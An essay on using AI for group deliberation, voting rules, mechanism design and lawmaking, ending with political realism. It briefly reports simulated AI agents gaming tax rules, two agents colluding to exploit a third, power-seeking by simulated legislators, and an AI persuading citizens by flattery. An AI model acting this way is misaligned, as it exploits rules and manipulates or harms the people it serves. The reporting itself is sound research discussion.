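The requirement that the rule work for any set of rankings is often the easiest to relax. Suppose voters are choosing a tax rate, and each has a favourite and likes other rates less the further they are from it in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other rate. Discussion can bring people's rankings closer to this pattern. In 2013 Christian List and colleagues found that rankings fitted it better after deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue using balanced briefing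 materials. The improvement was smaller on issues that were already prominent.

A designer could also count how strongly people feel, which Arrow's rankings leave out. If Anna needs the clinic far more than the others need anything, a points system could decide in her favour. But people have no agreed way to compare how strongly each of them feels, and those who know how the count works have reason to exaggerate. Or the town could give up on a full ranking and draw lots among options that beat one another in a circle.

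It is often better to look for a fourth option. Suppose an architect designs a smaller school with a clinic inside and a low flood bank around it, and every voter ranks it second. It then beats each of the original options by two votes to one. AI could be very useful for finding such options, since it can draft and compare thousands of proposals. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Social Choice* that voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum had no option between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, although an intermediate one might have had more support.

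When people are only dividing a fixed sum, some majority can always gain by voting for a different division. If three districts share £90 million equally, two of them can vote to take £45 million each and leave the third with nothing. The third can then offer one of those two more than £45 million to switch sides, and the bargaining can continue without end.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is the best-known attempt to have AI write a statement that a divided group will accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it from two language models and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

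In a typical session, about five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spends five minutes writing a private opinion, and they never talk to one another. The first model uses these opinions to draft candidate group statements. The second predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates. The system then combines the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Participants rank the leading candidates themselves, then write criticisms of the winner. The first model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, the system selects among them in the same way, and participants rank those too. Finally, each person chooses between the winners of the two rounds. One question takes about 15 minutes.

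The Schulze method has to break one of Arrow's conditions. Its choice between two statements can depend on what else is on the list, so adding a losing statement can change which one wins. The first model writes the list, which gives the model's designers some of the power of an official who sets the order of voting. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledge that the original system had no mechanism for making the candidate statements diverse or representative, beyond not proposing the same one twice.

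Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators by having one member of each of 75 six-person groups mediate. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no fairer as summaries of people's opinions. The mediators were amateurs, and this comparison left out the round of criticism, so we don't know how the machine would do against a professional with time to revise.

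The experiment also measured how divided each group was, using the percentage-point gap between the shares on each side of an issue. A larger gap means less division: a group that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. It did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. But when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, people seemed to converge about as much, so the procedure of private mediation may matter more than who mediates.

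The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as those of the majority. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

Two hundred people, chosen to represent the UK population, then used the system in a virtual citizens' assembly over three weeks in 2023. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert evidence, and the system does not check facts, so a group whose members share a false belief could agree on it.

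### Later trials and criticism

People may not want AI to mediate. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation when AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The participants did not see what an AI mediator produces, and good experiences might change their minds.

Some critics object to seeking consensus at all. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued in 2025 that a system that searches for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argued the same year that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. For example, the designers of an early version of the machine could set it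 to weigh everyone's satisfaction equally or to consider only the least satisfied member. Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground need not mean agreement. A statement can record that the group accepts one point and disagrees about another, so a legislature at least knows what it has to vote on.

Group size is another problem, because a statement that a million people will endorse may have almost no content. Tessler and colleagues suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results. People could check the result at each layer. But layering can also distort the outcome. If each layer simply followed a majority of six in ten, a view held by only 216 of the 1,000 residents (6 × 6 × 6) could prevail, provided they sat at the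 right tables. Random seating would make that very unlikely, and the weight the machine gives to minorities might also help.

Even a perfect mediator needs people to write, read and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit and gives each user an AI agent that deliberates for them. Users can read what their agent has said and correct it. This saves time, but a person whose agent does the listening has fewer chances to change their mind. *Agora* (2026) instead uses AI to teach people how to find consensus themselves.

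### Representing a disagreement fairly

Where a group has no common position, several statements might summarize its views more honestly than one. Fish and colleagues propose a method called *generative social choice*, which produces a short list of statements that represent views in proportion to how many people hold them. The method uses a language model to predict how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, and to write the statement that would most please a given number of people in a group, measured by the least satisfied of them. If that number is the whole group, the result is a lowest common denominator, and if it is one, the result may suit nobody else.

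If five statements are to represent 100 people, each should represent 20 of them. The method finds the statement that would best please some 20 of the 100, assigns it to them, sets them aside, and repeats the process with the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that the finished list satisfies what they call *balanced justified representation*. This means that no 20 people would all rate the same alternative statement at or above some level of approval while each rated their assigned statement below that level. The guarantee covers every possible statement, including those nobody has thought of.

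The proof assumes that the model answers both kinds of question perfectly, which no real model does. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the answers get worse. A neglected group then has to be somewhat larger, or considerably more dissatisfied, before the method is certain to protect it. Their version of the method also limits the total length of the list, so that nine people who agree get nine times as much space as one who doesn't.

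In an August 2024 pilot, Fish and colleagues used a language model to draw up five statements on abortion from the opinions of 100 Americans. They asked another 100 to rate the statements, then matched 20 people to each statement so that the overall ratings were as high as possible. Of these 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for a list that the same model wrote in response to a single plain request, so most of the success came from the model and the matching. The proportional method did better at limiting the size of groups with a shared complaint. The largest such group had five members, against nine for the plain list. Both lists met the proportionality guarantee, which only a group of at least 20 would have broken.

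The method avoids Arrow's problem because it doesn't produce a single ranking for the group, but that also makes it less useful to a director. Three of the five statements on abortion were clearly in favour of legal access, one was against, and one expressed discomfort but accepted abortion in cases of special hardship. A legislature that read them would understand the public better but would still have to choose a policy.

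### Two larger proposals

Full-stack alignment is a proposal to change what institutions know about people's aims. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as simultaneously aligning AI systems and institutions with what people value. The paper argues that the present arrangement loses information about those values at every level. For example, when someone joins a social network to find meaningful connection, the recommendation system records this as engagement, the company as daily active users, and the stock market as quarterly revenue. An AI that served the company perfectly would therefore still fail the user.

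Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences record too little information. Preference data can show that a person puts career before family, but not whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. If two groups rank free speech and content moderation in opposite orders, the rankings leave out the arguments that might help them reach a compromise. Plain written principles are too vague, because "be fair" can mean almost anything. Edelman and colleagues want *thick models of value*, which record what a person cares about, why, and how it relates to their other values and to those they share with others. An assistant with such a model might infer that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life.

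Information of this kind could help a mediator find the fourth option that breaks a cycle. However, someone has to decide what is a value and what is only a craving or a fashion, and a director could misuse that decision to dismiss inconvenient wishes. Edelman and colleagues reply that a thick model is like a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what people say. They also argue that economists already make such judgements when they exclude choices that result from addiction. That is true, but it shows only that such judgements are unavoidable, and a director could still misuse them. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

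In *Building Political Superintelligence*, the political economist Andy Hall proposes giving citizens *political superintelligence*, meaning tools that help them, their representatives and institutions see what is happening, understand trade-offs, contest power and act more effectively. He divides the work into three layers. In the first, AI would inform people about politics. In the second, it would represent them through automated delegates that follow council meetings, file comments and suggest how to vote. The third consists of rules to stop the companies that own the AI from controlling the delegates.

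Hall acknowledges that this is far off. In his group's research, AI models advised left-wing Japanese voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because the models could read the party's website more easily than newspapers. Agents given repetitive, grinding work increasingly adopted the persona of aggrieved Marxists. Small changes in wording reversed an AI's advice on shareholder votes. When he asked agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they got almost nothing done.

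He treats these as design problems, and better models may well solve most of them. He also concedes that many political problems come from conflicts of values that greater intelligence cannot resolve. Anna, Ben and Carla could each have a flawless delegate, and the delegates would find the cycle at once. They might then bargain and settle on the combined building. But if they were dividing a budget, they would only learn sooner that two of them could always do better by leaving out the third.

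### Who pays, and who acts on the result

People can agree on a statement without agreeing to pay for what it proposes. After the virtual assembly's discussions, 80 per cent of participants favoured reaching net zero carbon emissions, but nobody had asked them to accept a particular fuel tax, and no policy depended on their answer. A vague aim gains support partly because it leaves out who will pay, so a machine designed to find the most widely endorsed statement may select one that leaves this out too.

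People who build such tools share this worry. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, where 57 participants voted on 33 statements. The broadest support went to the prediction that most of today's AI tools for cooperation would fail against the incentives of real politics. The workshop also discussed Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses AI to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies and won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026. Many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one extending HPV vaccination to men. The party takes no position on divisive issues and puts them to a direct vote.

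Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would take part in good faith when something was at stake. They present the machine's statements as a starting point for later negotiation, not as decisions. They also describe a case in which public discussion settled a high-stakes question. Over 20 years, American patients, doctors and advocates helped remake the rule for allocating donated kidneys, although any new rule moves some patients down the list. AI could have shortened the drafting and consultation, but perhaps not the time people needed to accept the outcome.

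Another reply is to make the public's answer binding on the authorities, so that participants know they will have to live with it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale for decisions about AI that could apply to other subjects. At level 1, a public process only advises. At level 2, its decision takes effect unless the authority vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance, and at level 3 there is no veto. At level 4, the process also starts automatically under agreed conditions, and at level 5 it controls its own rules as well. Binding decisions would make people think harder about drawbacks, but would also give them more reason to lie to the mediator about their views. Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving up the scale with a process that is easy to manipulate can commit everyone to a bad decision.

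In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Weinberg (2026) argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that the remaining constraints are political and bureaucratic. Fort Collins, Colorado, has used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a land-use dispute. But most public bodies lack the staff to judge such a system, the contracts that would let them audit it and the legal authority to govern it. They depend on private suppliers, whose aims differ from theirs.

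Weinberg's examples suggest that some of the problems are also technical. He reports that AI summaries tend to smooth over disagreement. He imagines a state that asks for comments on health care, where residents are split between rural clinics and urban hospitals but the summary describes broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Methods such as generative social choice address this fault. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether a tool preserves minority views, and would bar tools that fail from public use. He also wants participants to see how the system classified what they wrote.

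Advanced AI could supply much of the expertise that public bodies lack, and could check a summary against thousands of public comments in minutes. A council would still have to commission the check, publish the result and act on it, even when it preferred a more flattering summary. Hall proposes starting with shareholder votes and school boards, where failures do little harm. Successes there would show that the tools work, but would be weaker evidence about decisions on national taxes, where the losing side has far more at stake and more reason to fight the result.

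## Designing rules with AI

Once people agree on an aim, they need rules that achieve it even when everyone acts in their own interest. *Mechanism design*, the branch of economics that studies how to write such rules, works backwards from the desired outcome. AI is well suited to this work because a computer can test far more rules than a committee can. But economists have proved that some combinations of goals are impossible under any rules, including those designed by a superintelligence.

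### An auction that rewards honesty

Suppose a town wants to lease its market hall to the trader who can make the most of it. The lease is worth £50,000 to Dina, £40,000 to Emil and £30,000 to Farah, but the town doesn't know these figures. If it asks the traders, all three have reason to exaggerate. If it invites sealed bids and charges the winner their own bid, each trader will bid less than the lease is worth to them, and Dina may lose by bidding too low.

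In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Dina pays £40,000 for a lease worth £50,000 to her. Bidding £45,000 would change nothing, and bidding £39,000 would lose her the lease. Emil could win only by bidding more than £50,000, and he would then pay £50,000 for something worth £40,000 to him. A trader's bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so an honest bid is best whatever the others do.

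The economist William Vickrey published this analysis in 1961. It assumes that traders know what the lease is worth to them, care only about their own gain and bid independently. If Dina paid Emil to stay away, the price would fall to £30,000.

### What no rules can achieve

Elections rarely use payments, and without them it is harder to give people a reason to vote honestly. Suppose nine voters choose between a clinic, a school and a flood wall, and the option with the most votes wins. Four people like the clinic best, three like the school best, and two like the flood wall best but prefer the school to the clinic. If everybody votes honestly, the clinic wins. If the two flood wall supporters vote for the school instead, the school wins five votes to four, which they prefer.

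In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no voting rule in a broad class can stop voters from sometimes getting a better result by misreporting their rankings, unless one voter is a dictator whose top choice always wins. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* covers rules that choose one winner from three or more options, each of which could win. The rules must also accept any rankings voters submit and not use chance.

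The theorem doesn't establish how often people vote strategically. To do so, they have to predict how others will vote and work out the best response, which can take an enormous amount of calculation under some voting rules. AI advisers could help with both, so strategic voting might become more common as AI improves. A designer can avoid the problem by giving up one of the theorem's assumptions. With only two options and a simple majority vote, nobody gains by voting against their real preference. Drawing one ballot at random and following it also removes any reason to lie, but it may impose an option that nearly everyone dislikes.

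Satterthwaite and the economist Roger Myerson proved another limit in 1983, for a sale between one buyer and one seller. Suppose the town wants to buy a farmer's field for its flood wall. The field's value to each side is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £100,000, and neither knows the other's figure. Ideally, the sale would go ahead whenever the town values the field more than the farmer does. The town could borrow the idea behind the second-price auction and pay the figure the farmer names, while the farmer receives the figure the town names. Each would then do best by naming the field's true value to them. But if the farmer names £50,000 and the town £80,000, somebody else has to supply the missing £30,000.

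The *Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that every rule misses some worthwhile sales, however its payments are designed. It assumes that the two valuations are independent and private, that their ranges overlap, that both sides care only about their expected gain, that either side may walk away, and that no outsider contributes money. With the figures above, the best possible rule allows the sale only if the field is worth at least £25,000 more to the town than to the farmer. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales then fall through, but these are the least valuable ones, so only about 16 per cent of the total gain is lost.

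Greater intelligence does not let a designer escape either theorem, but it might change whether the theorems' assumptions hold. Suppose an AI could tell from soil maps and accounts that the field was worth £20,000 to £30,000 to the farmer and £60,000 to £70,000 to the town. The ranges would no longer overlap, and both sides would always gain from a sale at a fixed price of £45,000. But once farmers knew how the AI made its estimates, they would have a reason to make their fields look more valuable.

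### Searching for rules by computer

In 2002 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proposed *automated mechanism design*, in which a computer searches for the best rules for a particular case. The designer specifies the possible outcomes, how likely people are to have various preferences, and a goal. The computer needs to consider only rules under which people do best by telling the truth. If people would reach some result by lying under one set of rules, another set could convert their honest answers into the same lies and produce the same result.

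Suppose two traders want to lease a market hall, and the lease is equally likely to be worth any amount up to £100,000 to each of them. A second-price auction raises £33,333 on average. A computer testing minimum prices would find that £25,000 raises the average to £37,500, £50,000 raises it to £41,667, and £75,000 brings it back to £33,333. It would choose £50,000 if told to maximise revenue, even though the hall would then stay empty a quarter of the time, but would set no minimum if told to give the lease to the trader who values it most. Choosing a goal is harder for a whole society, and as Pournaras and colleagues point out, there is no established science of what to optimise.

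The search for rules also grows quickly as more people are involved. With ten people and five possible valuations each, a complete set of rules must specify what happens in 9,765,625 cases. Researchers have therefore turned to machine learning, in which a system generates rules, tests them on simulated people, and adjusts them based on the responses.

### The AI Economist

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to design an income tax. Its main simulated economy is a small grid where four or ten AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. Some workers earn more per house than others. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, an AI planner sets a tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers.

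The workers and the planner all learn by trial and error. The workers try to earn as much as they can after tax for as little labour as possible, and the planner tries to raise social welfare. Zheng and colleagues used two measures of welfare: the workers' average well-being, weighted towards lower earners, and equality multiplied by productivity. Training both the workers and the planner at once is unstable, because workers who have just adjusted to one tax face another, and the planner sees the reactions of workers who haven't adjusted yet. The researchers therefore trained the workers on random tax rates first, and let the planner start optimising once the workers could respond sensibly to many taxes.

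They compared the planner's taxes with no tax, a simplified version of the American federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates the best rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that meets the formula's assumptions, the planner arrived at almost the same rates as the formula. In the trading economy with four workers, the planner's taxes beat the Saez tax by 8 per cent on the first measure of welfare and 12 per cent on the second. With ten workers, the gains were 2 and 8.6 per cent.

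The Saez formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. In the simulation, when the planner raised the rate on a bracket that only the best builder reached, that builder bought less wood and stone, and the poorest workers earned less.

The workers also learned to avoid tax. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the rate is 50 per cent on the first 100 coins earned in a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 100 in tax, while one who earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays only 60. High earners found tricks like this without being programmed to, and the planner's taxes still performed better than the others.

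Zheng and colleagues argue that the method escapes the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to each new policy. This holds only for reactions that the simulation allows, and its workers can't emigrate, work for cash or lobby for an exemption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of the taxes depends on which measure of welfare the designer picks. Zheng and colleagues said that the results were not ready for use as real policy. They also could not explain the tax schedules intuitively, which would make it hard for a finance minister to defend one.

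### Democratic AI

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested a rule learned by an AI on people and let them vote on it. In each round of the game, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a referee divides it among the players. One player always receives ten coins, and in the most unequal version the other three receive two each.

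The researchers compared the AI's rule with three others. Strict egalitarian division gives everyone the same share. The libertarian rule gives back 1.6 coins for each coin a player put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their own coins they contributed. If the richer player puts in five of ten coins and the others put in everything they have, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

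| Player | Puts in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer player | 5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Each poorer player | 2 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal division, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so people stop contributing. The libertarian rule encourages contributions but leaves the players as unequal as before. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example loses half of what they put in. In the experiment, the poorer the other players were, the less the richer players contributed under this rule, which left less to share.

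To find a better rule, the researchers recorded people playing and trained neural networks to imitate how they played and voted. An AI then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations. The researchers tested its rule with new human players, used the results to improve the imitations, and repeated the process. The final rule pays people according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

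People played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted between the two. The AI's rule won 66 per cent of votes against strict egalitarian division, 61 per cent against the libertarian rule and 54.5 per cent against the liberal egalitarian one. In the most unequal games it got 47 per cent against the liberal egalitarian rule, a statistical tie. It also won 63 per cent against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote.

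Koster and colleagues also trained a version on perfectly rational simulated players instead of imitations of people. When players started with unequal amounts, this version paid mostly the three poorer players, who held most of the votes. The richer player soon stopped contributing, which left everybody with less, so real players preferred the rule trained on human data by 57 per cent to 43.

The ballot avoided the Gibbard–Satterthwaite problem. Players chose between only two rules, and the chance of playing the final rounds under each rule equalled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting strategically. National politics is more complicated than this game, which took less than half an hour. Koster and colleagues warn that a system trained to win votes could favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they deny that their results support "AI government".

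### Societies of language models

More recent simulations use language models as the citizens. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, gave 100 simulated workers jobs, incomes and opinions based on American census data. Another language model acted as planner and adjusted the tax brackets after each simulated year. Its taxes raised social welfare by 93 per cent over actual American rates. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner improves on the Saez solution, but in their detailed comparison a tuned Saez tax did better, with a gain of 114 per cent. (They found that tax by starting from the planner's and adjusting it.)

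There is reason to doubt gains that large. In this version of the simulation, a language model decides whether each worker is satisfied with the tax, and a dissatisfied worker can lose half their well-being. The researchers chose the size of that penalty, and a worker who becomes satisfied could double their well-being score without earning any more. When Karten and colleagues let a group of three workers elect the planner, two of them kept electing each other and left the third about 25 per cent worse off. Majorities do exploit minorities in real politics, but the models were also trained on many descriptions of this and may have been reproducing them.

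*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small state with 17 agents, including ten citizens, four legislators and a prime minister. Each agent had an invented biography with traumas and hidden aims, and the state faced a budget crisis and a water shortage. With a minimal constitution and open debate, the agents scored 1.85 on an index of power-seeking. A charter of principles reduced this to 0.92, and adding an AI mediator reduced it to 0.45. The agents also passed nine policies instead of two.

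The charter worked by adding its principles to the AI legislators' instructions, and the index counted phrases in what they said and wrote, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate. So the experiment shows that language models told to respect minorities talk less about suppressing them, but a real constitution has to restrain politicians who have their own reasons to ignore it. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran each version only a few times and that the index may miss subtle manipulation.

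Simulations like these are more useful for finding faults than for certifying that a rule is safe. If simulated taxpayers find a way to avoid a tax, the loophole is in the rules, and real taxpayers may find it too. Real people with more time or better accountants might also find loopholes that the simulated taxpayers missed. Using simulated people to estimate how strongly real people would react is also risky, because even realistic simulations can get the size of an effect badly wrong.

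The simulations give more direct evidence about societies of AI agents. Törnberg proposes giving matched groups of agents different institutions and comparing the results. He has described a scientific journal for AI researchers where this could be tried. He also warns that principles from human institutions may not work for agents, because people can copy, replace or reconfigure them. For the same reason, a rule that works well among agents may fail among people.

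### From a game to a constitution

Players in Koster's game could only divide a few coins between two accounts, but people living under a constitution can do things its drafters never thought of. Since drafters can't list every case, they use broad terms such as "due process" and leave judges to apply them. AI could foresee many more cases and write a rule for each, but more rules would make it harder for people to know what the law requires of them, and people can exploit every exception.

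Some loopholes appear only when two rules are combined. Germany's 1919 constitution let the president issue emergency decrees, which parliament could cancel, but it also let him dissolve parliament. In July 1930 parliament cancelled a decree on public finances, so President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued a new version. AI could be very good at finding such combinations, since thousands of agents could look for ways to abuse a draft before anyone adopted it. The drafters would still have to decide whether closing such a loophole was worth weakening the president in a real emergency.

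Circumstances also change. Before 1832, Old Sarum sent two members to the British Parliament although almost nobody lived there, while the industrial town of Manchester had none of its own. A designer who expects people to move can have seats reallocated after every census. No rule can adjust automatically to a change that nobody foresaw, so somebody must have the power to revise it, and they could abuse that power.

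Much of what makes a constitution work is not in the text. The US Constitution does not fix the number of Supreme Court judges, so a party that controlled Congress and the presidency could lawfully add enough to control the Court's decisions. Congress has kept the number at nine since 1869, and in 1937 a Senate dominated by Democrats blocked a Democratic president's plan to add up to six more. An AI trained on this history could write the number nine into another country's constitution, but it could not make politicians refrain from exploiting other gaps in the text. Törnberg cites research showing that an organisation's formal structure can diverge from what its members do, so even a designer who had checked every clause would need to keep watching how people used them.

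### AI in real lawmaking

Governments already use AI for smaller parts of this work. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a ChatGPT-drafted ordinance on stolen water meters. Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who proposed it, told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote. Staff at the US House of Representatives have software that uses AI to show how a bill would change existing law. In both cases people chose the policy and used AI to work on the text.

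The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence ecosystem", as Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* recounts. The Cabinet also set up an office to run the system and aimed to cut lawmaking time by up to 70 per cent, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE Cabinet approves AI powered legislative system*. The following month, officials presented the plan to more than 120 federal and local government leaders (UAE Legislation, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2025).

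In a January 2026 white paper, the UAE government says it wants a live digital model of the country's laws, linked to the courts and public services, that would propose amendments and simulate their effects on the economy and society, according to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). The paper describes AI as an assistant to legislators, with people making the decision at every critical point.

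As of 20 November 2026, the system was still in development. In a speech reported in Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), Maryam Al Hammadi, the secretary-general of the Cabinet, said the government hoped to make it available in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists. Specialists would review its drafts. She still described the 70 per cent cut as a target, so there is no result yet. According to WAM's *مريم الحمادي* (2026), the government had already updated about 90 per cent of federal legislation in an earlier programme, so the state of the country's laws would not be a fair test of the system.

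The target measures speed, and much of the time it takes to make a law may go on consultation and debate. If these take up four months out of ten, even instant drafting would save only 60 per cent of the time. Reaching the 70 per cent target would mean giving people less time to object. A better test of the system would be how often specialists reject its drafts and how often the government has to correct the resulting laws.

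## Political realism: power, disagreement and consent

Even good rules have to be adopted, and people who do well under the old rules often have the power to block them. Suppose a country bans foreign sugar. Lifting the ban would save ten million households £14 a year each, or £140 million in all. It would cost a thousand sugar growers £40,000 a year each, or £40 million. The country would be £100 million a year better off overall. But a grower who may lose £40,000 will pay lobbyists, press the local member of parliament and remember the issue at the next election, while hardly any household will do that to save £14.

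Niccolò Machiavelli described this imbalance in *The Prince*, written around 1513. He thought nothing was harder or more dangerous than introducing a new order, because the innovator makes enemies of everyone who did well under the old one and gets only lukewarm help from those who may do well under the new one. Supporters hold back partly because they fear opponents who have the law on their side, and partly because people don't believe in new things until they have long experience of them. Machiavelli concluded that founders need armed force of their own to succeed.

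He is an early member of the tradition of *political realism*, the view that power, conflict and the need for order come before moral ideals when we judge what politics can do. Realism in international relations is a narrower theory about how states treat one another when no government stands above them. Its best-known founder, Hans Morgenthau, assumed that statesmen "think and act in terms of interest defined as power", a passage quoted in The American Interest's *The Dangerous Blinders of Realism* (2019). Someone can reject that account of foreign policy and still accept what political realists say about domestic reform.

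### Politics as engineering

In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), Morgenthau attacked the belief that science could solve social problems as it had solved physical ones. He described rationalists as believing that injustice comes from ignorance, that rational action is bound to succeed, and that conflicts would disappear or end in compromise if everyone followed reason. He traced the practical side of this belief to the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, who proposed that an academy of forty experts advise the king of France on government. An AI adviser to a cabinet would be a far more capable version of that academy.

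Morgenthau replied that all people want power, that no philosophy or political system can remove this desire, and that mastering politics therefore takes the wisdom and moral strength of a statesman, not the rationality of an engineer. Morgenthau, who had left Germany for the United States, pointed out that the Nazis' propaganda and gas chambers were models of technical rationality, which had made the Nazis more effective without improving their aims.

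He asserted much of this without testing it. An essay that shares the book's title, *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (2016), describes the book as a dogmatic tract by an author bewildered by American optimism. Zambernardi (2020), in *The limits of power*, finds two arguments in the book, the second much stronger than the first. The first is that society has too many interacting causes for anyone to follow. Zambernardi points out that this is a case for more science, since someone who knew all the causes and their links could overcome the problem by calculation. The second is that people who study society are part of it, and change it by announcing what they find.

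Advanced AI would weaken the argument from complexity, but it might strengthen the argument about observers, because a forecast from a system everybody trusts would change more people's behaviour than a professor's book. Morgenthau also thought that probabilities were of little use to statesmen, who face one unique situation at a time. That objection is much weaker now that AI systems forecast single events about as accurately as very good human forecasters.

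The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1947), in *Rationalism in Politics*, also criticized people who treat politics as engineering. He distinguished technical knowledge, which someone can write down, from practical knowledge, which people acquire only by working alongside somebody who has it. A cookery book contains the technique of cooking but not everything a good cook knows. Oakeshott's "Rationalist" thinks only technical knowledge counts, and so regards a society's inherited habits as clutter. The Rationalist wants to start from a blank sheet, find the one best solution to each problem and apply it everywhere.

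Practical knowledge in this sense is close to tacit knowledge, some of which AI can learn from examples. But AI has few examples of political skill to learn from, because party leaders make many of their deals in private and rarely record why a colleague changed her mind.

Oakeshott's own list of rationalist projects also weakens his argument. It includes votes for women and the Beveridge Report, the 1942 plan for Britain's welfare state, and both changed the country permanently. He could answer that he was criticising how rationalists think, not each of their decisions. But then calling a reform rationalist doesn't help a director predict whether it will fail. His doubts about pursuing ideals have held up better than his list, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* connects them with present-day realism.

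### Order and legitimacy

Most present-day realists start from Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). Williams called securing order, protection, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation the "first political question". A society has to answer this question before it can deal with matters such as schools or trade, and it has to keep answering it.

A state that keeps order by terrorising people has become part of the problem it was supposed to solve. Williams therefore added the *basic legitimation demand*, which requires a state to offer a justification of its power to everyone over whom it claims authority. Its ability to force them to obey doesn't count as a justification. He gave ancient Sparta as an example of rule without one. Spartan officials used to declare war on the Helots, the people Sparta had enslaved, each time they took office. Williams considered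 this warfare within a country's borders, not politics.

Legitimacy lets a government act against people's wishes without having to fight them. In 1955, 83 per cent of Swedish voters rejected driving on the right in an advisory referendum. Parliament decided on the change anyway in 1963, and drivers obeyed when it took effect in 1967. They could obey while still thinking parliament was wrong, as long as they accepted that it was entitled to decide.

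Williams observed that when a political decision goes against people, they learn that they have lost, which is different from learning that they were wrong. He thought that treating people as opponents could show them more respect than treating them as mistaken. The sugar growers understand that the country would gain £100 million a year, and they object because they would be paying for it. A director with a very capable AI will be tempted to forget this difference. If the system has worked out the best policy, anybody who still objects may seem not to have understood it.

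Consent can also be worthless. Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. He admitted that this principle is easy to apply to threats but much harder to apply to schooling or propaganda. A government could use AI to write each citizen a separate case for its rule, based on what that citizen tends to believe. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. Learning that an AI had flattered and misled them would give people a reason to give up the belief, but learning that it had persuaded them with good evidence would not.

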